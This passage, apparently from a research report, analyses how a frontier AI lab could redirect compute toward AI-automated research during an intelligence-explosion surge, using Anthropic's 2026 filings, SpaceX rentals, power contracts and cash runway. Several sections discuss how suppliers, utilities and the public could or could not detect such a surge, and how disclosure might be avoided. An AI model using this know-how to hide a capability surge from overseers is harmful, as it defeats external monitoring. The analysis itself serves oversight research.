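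Claude's share of the work was thus about twice AI-driven research's share of compute. The figures measure different things in slightly different periods, but the gap would make sense if people still directed the largest experiments and training runs.

What the 12% includes matters for a lab that wants to speed up. If it is mainly the cost of running Claude as a researcher, the lab could double that amount by taking chips from experiments and training. Those would fall from 88 units to 76, a cut of about 14%. If AI supplied all the research labour, the Greenblatt formula would give:

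2^0.55 × (76 ÷ 88)^0.45 ≈ 1.37

A 37% gain is about twice what the lab would get if it stopped serving customers. The gain at Anthropic would be smaller, because people still led most of the work and running twice as many copies of Claude would not double total research labour.

Moving chips from experiments to running AI researchers could slow a lab down if it already had more ideas than it could test. With ρ at −0.4, equal weights and a hundred times today's labour, doubling the AI workforce this way would slow research by about 5%. A lab in that position would do better to move chips from AI researchers to experiments.

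If the 12% also includes experiments that Claude directs, raising that share might only mean that Claude chooses more of the experiments. The number of experiments would stay the same, but the lab would gain if Claude chose them better than people did.

#### Final training runs and idle chips

A lab could also postpone training its next released model. By Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's 2024 spending, cancelling every final training run would have given the company's other research only about 11% more compute. That gain would not have justified a delay of more than a few months, because a lab needs new training runs to turn its discoveries into AI systems that are better at research.

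Some chips are idle at any given time. Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describe a hypothetical lab that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle. The idle chips include spares in case others fail, machines that are out of service, and new racks that have not started work. If the lab could use all of them for capabilities research, that research would go about 5% faster. The lab would still need spares, so the real gain would be smaller.

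Larsen and Dean want labs to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Under the Greenblatt formula, the cut in their example, from 64% to 15%, would reduce the pace of research by about half, while raising the share to 100% would increase the pace by only 22%. Because labs already use most of their chips for research, moving compute can slow research much more than it can speed it up.

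Outsiders would have trouble seeing a lab move chips from one research project to another. Anthropic's September post, quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, but only someone with the right access can verify it. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, including its compute measurements. Larsen and Dean propose regular public disclosures that an independent auditor would check. If no such arrangement were in place, a lab could change its priorities in a week without its suppliers or customers noticing.

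### Waiting for chips already on order

Labs have been growing so quickly that a few months of growth can add more computing power than they could take from customers. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That was more than the company spent in the first half of the year, and it had spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

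The number of chips has grown at a similar rate. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. This is lower than the two to three million you get by multiplying all the chips sold by OpenAI's share of operational compute, because many of the chips sold were not yet running. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million, and OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo.

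A lab growing this quickly can add to its research compute by keeping the number of chips that serve customers constant and giving all the new ones to research. If serving customers takes 30% of today's compute, research will have gained as many chips as customers now use once total compute has grown by 30%. That takes about ten weeks at fourfold annual growth and about three and a half months at 2.5-fold growth.

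The table compares these options, assuming that serving starts at 30% of compute, total compute grows fourfold a year, and research compute has an exponent of 0.45.

| What the lab does | Research compute | Faster research, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes half of serving compute | 1.21 times | 9% |
| Takes all serving compute | 1.43 times | 17% |
| Waits three months and divides new chips as it does now | 1.41 times | 17% |
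| Waits three months and gives all new chips to research | 1.59 times | 23% |
| Waits a year and divides new chips as it does now | 4 times | 87% |
| Waits a year and gives all new chips to research | 5.3 times | 112% |

A lab that kept its serving compute constant would still give up revenue from growing demand, and customers who wanted to use more AI might face limits or higher prices. Better software would partly offset this by letting the same chips answer more requests, but Axios notes that usage has been growing faster than efficiency gains have reduced the cost of compute.

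Much of the benefit from new deliveries would go into maintaining the present pace of research, because labs have relied on rapid growth in compute for years and improvements get harder to find as research advances. The extra compute from holding back customer growth would more clearly raise that pace.

#### How firm the deliveries are

Past growth in spending is an imperfect guide to how much compute a lab will receive under contracts it has already signed. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was for short-term capacity, so a lab that had to rely on its older contracts would have grown more slowly.

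Published delivery schedules cover only part of the expected growth. The clearest is in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which describes Anthropic's five-year lease of more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). The first racks had begun to arrive by August 2026, and the rest were due in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, an average of more than 60 megawatts every three or four weeks.

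Five new data centres will provide 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for this programme:

| Site | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW |
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW |
| River Bend | 245 MW |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW |
| Abernathy | 168 MW |

These buildings will house the TPUs, so adding the two capacity figures together would count the same capacity twice. Developers borrowed the money before they began construction. If a building is late, Anthropic could have chips and nowhere to install them. Installing chips in a finished data centre is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

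In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. The TPU lease would add about a fifth to Anthropic's capacity. To quadruple its computing power again in 2027, Anthropic would need to roughly triple its electrical capacity by adding 10 to 12 gigawatts. The lease would supply only about a tenth of that increase.

Most of the rest would have to come from larger agreements with companies such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both in April, but the capacity will arrive over several years. Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of its Trainium chips running for Anthropic in 2026.

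OpenAI's forecast also suggests slower growth. The company expected its electrical capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold a year before that. A lab in this position could still double its research compute within a year under existing plans, but it could not count on another fourfold increase.

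### Google's larger reserve

Google could redirect far more chips than Anthropic or OpenAI because it owns a huge number that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, does not use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, of which perhaps four million were running. DeepMind's share is very uncertain. Epoch AI puts it between one million and 2.5 million, including the chips that serve DeepMind's models.

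If Google gave DeepMind all four million chips, the lab would have between 1.6 and 4 times as many as it has now, without buying anything. Google could not easily do this, because about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Taking chips from those customers would break agreements and attract attention immediately.

The chips Google uses internally would be easier to move. Many run recommender systems, which choose what to show users. Google could reassign these chips without asking a supplier or canceling a customer's contract, though it would lose some revenue if the recommendations got worse. Meta could do something similar. It owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from mid-2025 split its chips about equally between leading AI work and recommender systems. Either company could therefore draw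 on a large reserve for a surge that Anthropic and OpenAI do not have.

### Chips that are hard to use together

All these calculations treat compute as a single pool, but a lab cannot always move work from one type of chip to another. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Software that runs well on one type usually needs changes to run well on another. Epoch AI converts them all into H100 equivalents using their maximum speeds, but a chip may run much slower on a particular job.

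The chips are also in many places. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had a million or more H100 equivalents, about half a million of them in Trainium chips on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Its newer contracts spread its capacity further. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a draft of the prospectus includes commitments to Google Cloud, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and other cloud companies, as well as a very large purchase of TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Forlini reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

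Differences between chips should matter less as AI gets better at programming. Thousands of capable AI engineers could rewrite a lab's software for each type of chip much faster than its human staff could. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program suggests that AI is well suited to such work.

The distance between data centers is a harder obstacle, mainly for large training runs. A lab can run AI researchers at any site, since each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, and chips that have been answering customers' requests are already set up for this. It can also easily spread small experiments across sites. But a large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the lab has to free enough chips at one site or accept slower communication between several.

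A lab that stopped serving customers could start running more AI researchers on the freed chips within days. It would have more trouble using those chips for experiments close in size to its leading training runs, the kind it would most likely lack.

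## When new chips and power would be needed, and who would notice

If a lab has moved every chip it can spare into research and still runs short, it has to get more compute from another company. New chips usually take more than a year to arrive. Chips already running in someone else's data centre can be available within weeks, but they cost more, and their owner may be a competitor. Any new site also needs electricity, which can take longer to arrange than the chips.

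### From a chip order to a working chip

The lead time for compute, from ordering it to having it in use, depends on several industries. A manufacturer such as TSMC takes months to make processors on silicon wafers, a process with more than a thousand steps. Companies such as SK Hynix and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a packaging plant joins the memory to the processors. Server makers build the finished chips into racks. The developer also needs a building with enough power and cooling ready before the racks arrive. A delay at any of these companies can hold up the whole order.

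Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its contracts involve a longer wait. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus. The developer, TeraWulf, disclosed the lease in July 2026 and will deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a commitment to buy Google TPU capacity that will start to arrive in 2028.

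The table sets these waits beside Anthropic's rental of running chips from SpaceX.

| Compute for Anthropic | Agreed | Available |
|---|---|---|
| First SpaceX rental | May 2026 | From May 2026, at the full fee from July |
| Enlarged SpaceX rental | By October 2026 | In full by December 2026, as Anthropic expects |
| Typical purchase | Any date | 12 to 18 months later |
| Kentucky campus | By July 2026 | Across 2027 and 2028 |
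| Later TPU capacity | By October 2026 | 2028 to 2031 |

Chips ordered on the first day of a surge would arrive after its fastest months. In the earlier example of a fading surge, with returns to software research (r) of 0.7, software doubles six times in just under eleven months. The chips arrive during the seventh or eighth doubling, when each doubling takes about four months. If they double the lab's research compute, research goes 37% faster under the Greenblatt formula. The chips could therefore prolong a fading surge, but they would arrive too late to help start one.

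If r is 1.3, new chips matter even less, because the surge would reach the limits of its software, or some other obstacle, long before the chips arrived.

A lab that wants new chips for a surge has to order them before the surge begins, when it can only guess how many it will need. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs. It has since ordered so much that a surge in the next year would run mainly on compute it has already ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, nearly twice the company's annualized third-quarter spending on compute.

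#### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic tries to shorten the wait for chips by committing to data centre buildings early. It puts off the larger commitment to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to a passage that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. Under this approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it. The first of these opened in 2026.

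If a surge began while such a building stood empty, the lab would have to wait only for chips, which it could install within weeks of delivery. The wait could be shorter if a supplier had finished chips to spare or another buyer gave up its place in the queue. Otherwise, the lab would have to wait for a manufacturer to make the chips.

Planned computing capacity can also fall through if a supplier doesn't secure a building or financing. Cape Fear Advisors found that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. But these risks mostly concern later years, since Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of its conditional or terminable commitments before October 2027.

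### Renting a cluster that already runs

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how much faster a lab can get chips that someone else has already installed. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok AI models and has two large clusters of Nvidia chips, Colossus 1 and Colossus II. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 chips. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise usage limits for customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

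*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 described a larger rental of about 325,000 chips across both clusters. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity, and $1.25 billion a month after that. Anthropic was therefore paying the full price about eight weeks after announcing the deal.

The companies then amended the agreements several times. In late September, Reuters reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the total at up to $84.5 billion, nearly double the figure known in May (龙, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*). By the time Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26, the total had reached $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it. If the price per chip has not changed since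 June, that monthly payment would cover about 800,000 chips.

#### What a rental could add to research

Even the smaller June rental could have made a large difference to Anthropic's research. If each of the 325,000 chips draws as much power as those at Colossus 1, together they need about 440 megawatts. If 30% of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts served customers, or about 420 megawatts, the rental supplied about as much compute as Anthropic could have freed by cutting off all its customers.

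Renting the chips also cost Anthropic far less ($3.75 billion a quarter at the June price) than the revenue it would have lost by cutting those customers off. A lab in a surge would therefore probably look for chips to rent before it took many from paying customers. Anthropic did not say how it divided the rented chips, but the higher usage limits suggest many went to customers.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which helped push up its costs. The company did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's total compute expense rose by 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. Compute cost 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents.

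Short-term compute also helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. The other main reason was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, as Rijo reports. Once all the SpaceX capacity has arrived, it will cost about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

#### How long the lab could keep the chips

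A lab can lose a rented cluster as quickly as it gained it. Under the first version of the SpaceX agreements, either company could give 90 days' notice to end them after three months. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic’s". Under the October version, SpaceX cannot give notice on one agreement until January 2027 or on the other until March, so Anthropic can count on the chips from the first until early April and those from the second until the end of May.

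A surge that began in December 2026 could therefore use all the rented chips for about four months, and some of them for almost six. SpaceX might want them back after that. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if Anthropic left. SpaceX also said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two clusters it was renting to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026).

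The short notice period also helps Anthropic, because it could return the chips after 90 days if the surge faded, whereas it would have to keep paying for a new data centre for years.

Other labs may not be able to copy the deal, because it requires an owner who is willing to give up a large cluster that is already running. SpaceX described a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", and Google and the start-up Reflection AI have also rented chips from the company. A lab that needed a second cluster as large as Colossus might have to outbid a company that was already using one.

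### Electricity for old and new sites

Data centre operators size the grid connection, transformers and cooling for the most power the chips can draw. Moving chips from customers to research changes the programs they run but does not raise that maximum, so a lab could give all its chips to research without asking anyone for more power.

The lab might still use more electricity in total. Customers send fewer requests at night, which leaves some chips partly idle. AI researchers can work around the clock, so those chips would draw more power, raising the lab's electricity bill. But the lab would need no new power contract as long as the site stayed within its existing limits.

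Adding chips at a new site is much slower. In 2024, Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest group of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that new data centres of more than 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years for a power connection. The wait is shorter in some other places, but even two years would be longer than most of the surges in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

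Connection rules also require developers to disclose their plans. Under Texas's Senate Bill 6 (2025), a customer that wants to connect 75 megawatts or more has to give details of its backup generators and disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere that could lead it to change or withdraw its request. The second requirement is meant to stop developers from filing several requests for one project, but it also means a utility can learn about a lab's other possible sites.

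#### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by building its own power plant. Some of Anthropic's planned data centres will have dedicated gas-fired generators on site, according to Global Data Center Hub, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel. The developer still has to get turbines, a gas supply and permits.

People nearby are also likely to notice a gas plant. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data center run by the AI company xAI. The company had applied for permits for only 15. The photographs showed how quickly the site's power supply was growing, but not what its chips were used for.

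#### Twenty years of power for five years of chips

Power contracts last much longer than a surge. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise each year and no cap on fuel costs. Its leases for Broadcom equipment last only five years, so the same site could go through four generations of chips before the power contract ended.

Global Data Center Hub considers power the tightest constraint on Anthropic's expansion, partly because of this mismatch. A lender can recover some money from used chips if the tenant stops paying, but a gas plant built for one data centre may have no other customer. Developers therefore want a tenant who will commit for decades.

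A new 20-year power contract suggests that a lab expects to need much more compute for a long time, as the largest labs already did in 2026. No lab would sign one just to get through a surge of a few months. Once a surge has begun, the only electricity likely to matter is at sites that are already connected or nearly finished.

### What suppliers and utilities could infer

A lab's chip supplier learns how many chips the lab wants, of what type and how urgently. A cloud provider also sees how heavily the lab uses the machines it rents. But neither necessarily learns why the lab wants the computing power. Anthropic attributed the first SpaceX rental to customer demand, and a lab in a surge could give the same explanation for a much larger order.

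The largest labs are growing so fast that an unusual order is hard to recognise. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's commitments to future purchases rose from at least $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026. Over the same period, its signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. A supplier that received another order for $10 billion would have had little reason to suspect a surge.

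#### What a cloud provider could see

A cloud provider may be able to tell some kinds of work apart without reading the lab's data. A large training run creates heavy traffic between chips inside the data centre, while serving customers creates more traffic with the outside. The provider could therefore notice if the lab began using its chips for large training runs instead of serving customers.

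A cloud provider would have more trouble noticing a switch from serving customers to running AI researchers. Both workloads run copies of a finished model on small groups of chips, so traffic between the chips could look much the same. The best clue might be fewer requests from outside. But Forlini reports that Anthropic has software that divides its work among different chips and cloud providers, so a provider that saw fewer requests might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had moved its customers to another cloud.

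Amazon, Google and Microsoft have better evidence of a surge than an ordinary supplier would, because they sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. If Anthropic ordered more chips while its service to customers became slower, each of them could see both changes. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may "prioritize their own compute needs", which is a more immediate danger to a surge than the risk that they use what they learn in their own strategies. A supplier that guessed a surge was under way could keep scarce chips for its own researchers.

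Renting from SpaceX doesn't avoid this problem, because SpaceX also trains its own models. In October, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about two and a half times as much each month as it had in June, so before Anthropic published its prospectus, SpaceX knew roughly how much more compute its competitor wanted.

#### What a utility could see

A utility measures how much electricity a site uses and when, so it could see a new site begin to draw power, or an old one start using as much at night as during the day. It could not tell from the meter whether the chips were serving customers, training a model or running AI researchers. The steadier load might also come from another tenant or from customers in other time zones.

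A utility learns about a new site much earlier, because a request for a connection has to include the site's size and when it will need power. But the request often comes from a developer, so the utility may not know which lab will use the site. And a building that Anthropic rents for one kind of chip could hold another by the time it opens.

#### What Anthropic Direct changes

Anthropic Direct moves much of this work from rival cloud companies to specialised partners. Forlini reports that the partners secure the property, power and facilities, and manage the data centres. One partner, Fluidstack, develops and operates data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic leases the equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

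Outsiders would see little of this expansion in Anthropic's own spending on property and equipment, which was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because the partners own or finance most of the assets. To track the company's growth, they would have to look at its leases and at the developers' filings, building permits and power contracts.

The arrangement could keep Amazon and Microsoft from seeing how Anthropic uses some of its chips, but more companies learn that Anthropic is expanding. By June 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen preliminary agreements for data centres in the United States, totalling over a gigawatt of capacity. The press learned of them four months before Anthropic published its prospectus, according to *anthropic turns to google to back massive data center push*.

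Using a partner can keep Anthropic's name off a grid application, but it does not hide Anthropic's plans from everyone involved. Google, a rival, designs the TPUs that Anthropic plans to use, and the two companies discussed having Google guarantee some of the rent. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre company's power purchase contract, so the electricity seller has a reason to examine Anthropic's finances.

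### What reaches the public

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had disclosed the terms of their first deal by May 6, so Bloomberg could not report them. Two weeks later, SpaceX published the price and the 90-day exit clause as it prepared to sell shares, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing then revealed how much the agreements had grown. If neither company had been going public in 2026, outsiders might have known little beyond the original announcement.

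SpaceX disclosed much less after its own share sale. By the end of October, it had not named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus. On May 29, the SEC's staff had asked whether SpaceX should file the full agreements. SpaceX replied that they were part of its ordinary business and that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic, partly because either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The short notice period, which made the chips less secure for Anthropic, helped SpaceX avoid publishing the full contracts.

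Readers of SpaceX's accounts could still see part of the change. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. The third-quarter share comes to about $1.68 billion a month, between the June and October prices in the Anthropic agreements. Readers could see that some company was renting a great deal of compute, but had to guess which one until Bloomberg identified it on October 29.

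Small suppliers usually reveal more than large ones. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic's $11.6 billion contract with the cloud company Akamai is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year, and Akamai named Anthropic when it reported the deal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a contract more than ten times as large, but it amounts to only about 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, and Alphabet's filings refer to Anthropic as "a private company".

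A small supplier may have to tell investors about a large order, so a lab that wanted to hide one from the public would do best to buy from the largest cloud companies. But those companies are also the suppliers most likely to be building competing models, and they might use what they learn from the order to improve them.

Anthropic's own disclosures have also mattered more since its shares began trading in November, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Rijo found that, before the listing, the commitment to Google's cloud stated in its prospectus rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions published a week apart. Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter, and an expensive rental would raise the costs it reports even if it did not name the supplier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped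 in the third quarter*, reported on the day Anthropic released the figures that it had returned to an operating loss.

Quarterly accounts would be too slow to warn anyone about a short surge. US rules generally give a newly listed company 45 days after a quarter ends to file them, and 90 days after its financial year ends to file the annual report. If Anthropic rented another cluster in early January 2027 as part of its ordinary business, the extra cost might not appear in its accounts until the middle of May. The accounts would also combine spending on research with spending on serving customers, so investors could see that Anthropic had paid for more chips without learning what it used them for.

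## Whether the lab could pay without raising money

Before its stock market listing, Anthropic published enough about its finances for outsiders to estimate how long it could fund a research surge from its cash and the revenue from its remaining customers.

### Cash against committed payments

Anthropic had $131.9 billion at the end of September 2026, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 东方财富网.

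However, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. EconoTimes took the payment dates from the version of the prospectus filed on November 10. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion, less than 8% of the total, in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The simplest estimate of the runway assumes that Anthropic has no revenue and no other costs, and that it keeps paying at the first year's rate:

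$131.9 billion ÷ $70.7 billion a year ≈ 1.9 years

But the payments rise after the first year. Anthropic then owes another $380.9 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year if it pays evenly. On that schedule, $131.9 billion would last about 18 months.

Anthropic has since received $91.6 billion from a share offering that closed in November. Investors paid $93.5 billion in total, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. On the day the offering closed, Anthropic also completed a private sale of $26.0 billion of shares without ordinary voting rights to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC.

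The two sales brought in $117.6 billion before fees. Together with the September balance, that makes about $249.5 billion, enough to cover the committed payments for about two and a half years from the end of September, even with no revenue.

### Adding revenue and other costs

Nolan reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The operating loss didn't reduce the company's cash, because the expenses included the non-cash charges for matching donations and for pay in shares. Without those items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $2.46 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

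The company's net loss for the quarter looks much worse, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The value of the notes in its accounts rose with Anthropic's valuation, and the company paid no cash for that increase. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

A runway estimate must also include costs other than compute, such as salaries. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, were about $14.5 billion. Compute was about $9.8 billion of that, so everything else cost about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year. With the $70.7 billion of committed payments, Anthropic needs about $89 billion in the first year and about $136 billion a year after that.

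The table shows how long the cash would last if revenue stayed at different fractions of its annualized third-quarter level of $67.8 billion.

| Revenue compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Cash used in the first year | Runway on the September balance | Runway with the share sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $89 billion | 16 months | 26 months |
| Half | $55 billion | 21 months | 35 months |
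| Three quarters | $38 billion | 25 months | 42 months |
| All, with no growth | $22 billion | 31 months | About 51 months |

All the runways start at the end of September 2026. They leave out tax, interest on the cash and any new purchases. They also leave out a $14.8 billion credit line, which would last about two months in the case with no revenue.

In the ordinary course of business, Anthropic might not use any of this cash for some time. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, and would cover the first year's costs if it averaged about a third more than in that quarter. From October 2027, revenue would have to be about twice its third-quarter level to cover costs. A lab that gave all its new chips to research would start spending its savings even if it kept every customer it had, because it had ordered those chips expecting revenue to grow.

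On these figures, Anthropic could easily afford a short surge. If it took half its serving compute for six months and its revenue halved, it would give up about $17 billion, or 7% of its cash after the share sales. It could even rent a second cluster. At the price of the enlarged SpaceX rental, about $3.1 billion a month, its cash would still last almost three years if revenue stayed flat.

The estimates are less reliable for a long surge. Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They would pay less as soon as the company served them less, and some would switch to a competitor permanently. The $900.9 billion also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under compute agreements with no fixed price. Most of that additional amount is for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031, so it would mainly shorten the longest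 runways in the table.

### Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

If Anthropic lost revenue, it would still have to pay for much of its compute, because its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum payments.

| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | About $17 billion |
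| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | About $7 billion |

The three minimums add up to about $276 billion, or 31% of Anthropic's total commitments. The averages are only a guide, since the company does not have to pay in equal instalments.

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, quotes the terms for Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Similar terms apply to Amazon. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end its agreement with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

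Suppose a contract requires a lab to pay at least $10 billion for a year, and the lab expects to use $7 billion of compute for customers and $3 billion for research. If half the customers leave, the lab needs only $6.5 billion of compute but still owes $10 billion. It can use the other $3.5 billion of compute for research at no extra charge, and it pays more only if its total use exceeds $10 billion.

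Once a lab has signed such a contract, the only cost of moving chips from customers to research is the lost revenue, and moving chips that would otherwise be idle costs nothing. Anthropic would lose roughly $6 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute it moved. But a lab whose customers were already leaving would have a strong reason to put its spare chips into research, since it couldn't save money by giving them up.

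The same terms make a long surge dangerous. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of its $518 billion in planned spending or had to pay it regardless of usage. The draft also included $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases that neither side can end unless the other defaults. The SpaceX rental is the main large expense Anthropic could drop at short notice, but it would then lose the chips.

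Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must order computing capacity years ahead, when it can only guess at the sales that will pay for it. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That leaves some room for disappointing sales, but the company's commitments have grown many times over since then. A lab that deliberately limited its customers' use would also use up the margin it had kept for bad luck.

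If the money did run short, Anthropic could ask its suppliers to let it pay later. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in the company and might prefer a delay to a default. But they would want to know why a company with strong demand for its product had stopped earning enough to pay them.

### Supplier financing that depends on growth

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic more money in future, but the terms, as Zinner describes them, could make it hard for a lab in a surge to get that money.

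Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion through December 2030 under an agreement from March 2026. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and partly on conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Google can postpone the part linked to revenue if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past. It had not drawn any of the money by the end of June.

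If Anthropic moved chips from customers to research, its revenue would fall and it could miss the targets. If it missed them, the money would be unavailable just as the company began to need it.

The effect would take time, though, because the targets use a full year of revenue. Anthropic earned about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its revenue in the first quarter of 2027 could fall more than 70% below the level of the third quarter of 2026 before the twelve-month total started to drop. By the third quarter of 2027, any quarterly revenue below the $17.0 billion of a year earlier would reduce the total. A surge of a few months in early 2027 might therefore leave the financing intact, unless the targets, which Anthropic has not published, rise quickly.

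Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each available when Anthropic reaches a compute capacity milestone under the companies' commercial agreements. Moving chips from customers to research would not necessarily affect those milestones. But a lab that tried to save money by putting off new capacity could miss them, so Amazon's money is of little use to a lab that wants to stay on its existing compute.

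Amazon's offer also has an end date, 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's July accounts as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the November share offering counts as such an event, the offer expires around May 2029.

Some other supplier financing is restricted to a narrow purpose or could reduce Anthropic's cash in a crisis. Broadcom provides a credit line that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon may recover the debt by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If Anthropic was counting on those payments, it would then have less cash than it expected.

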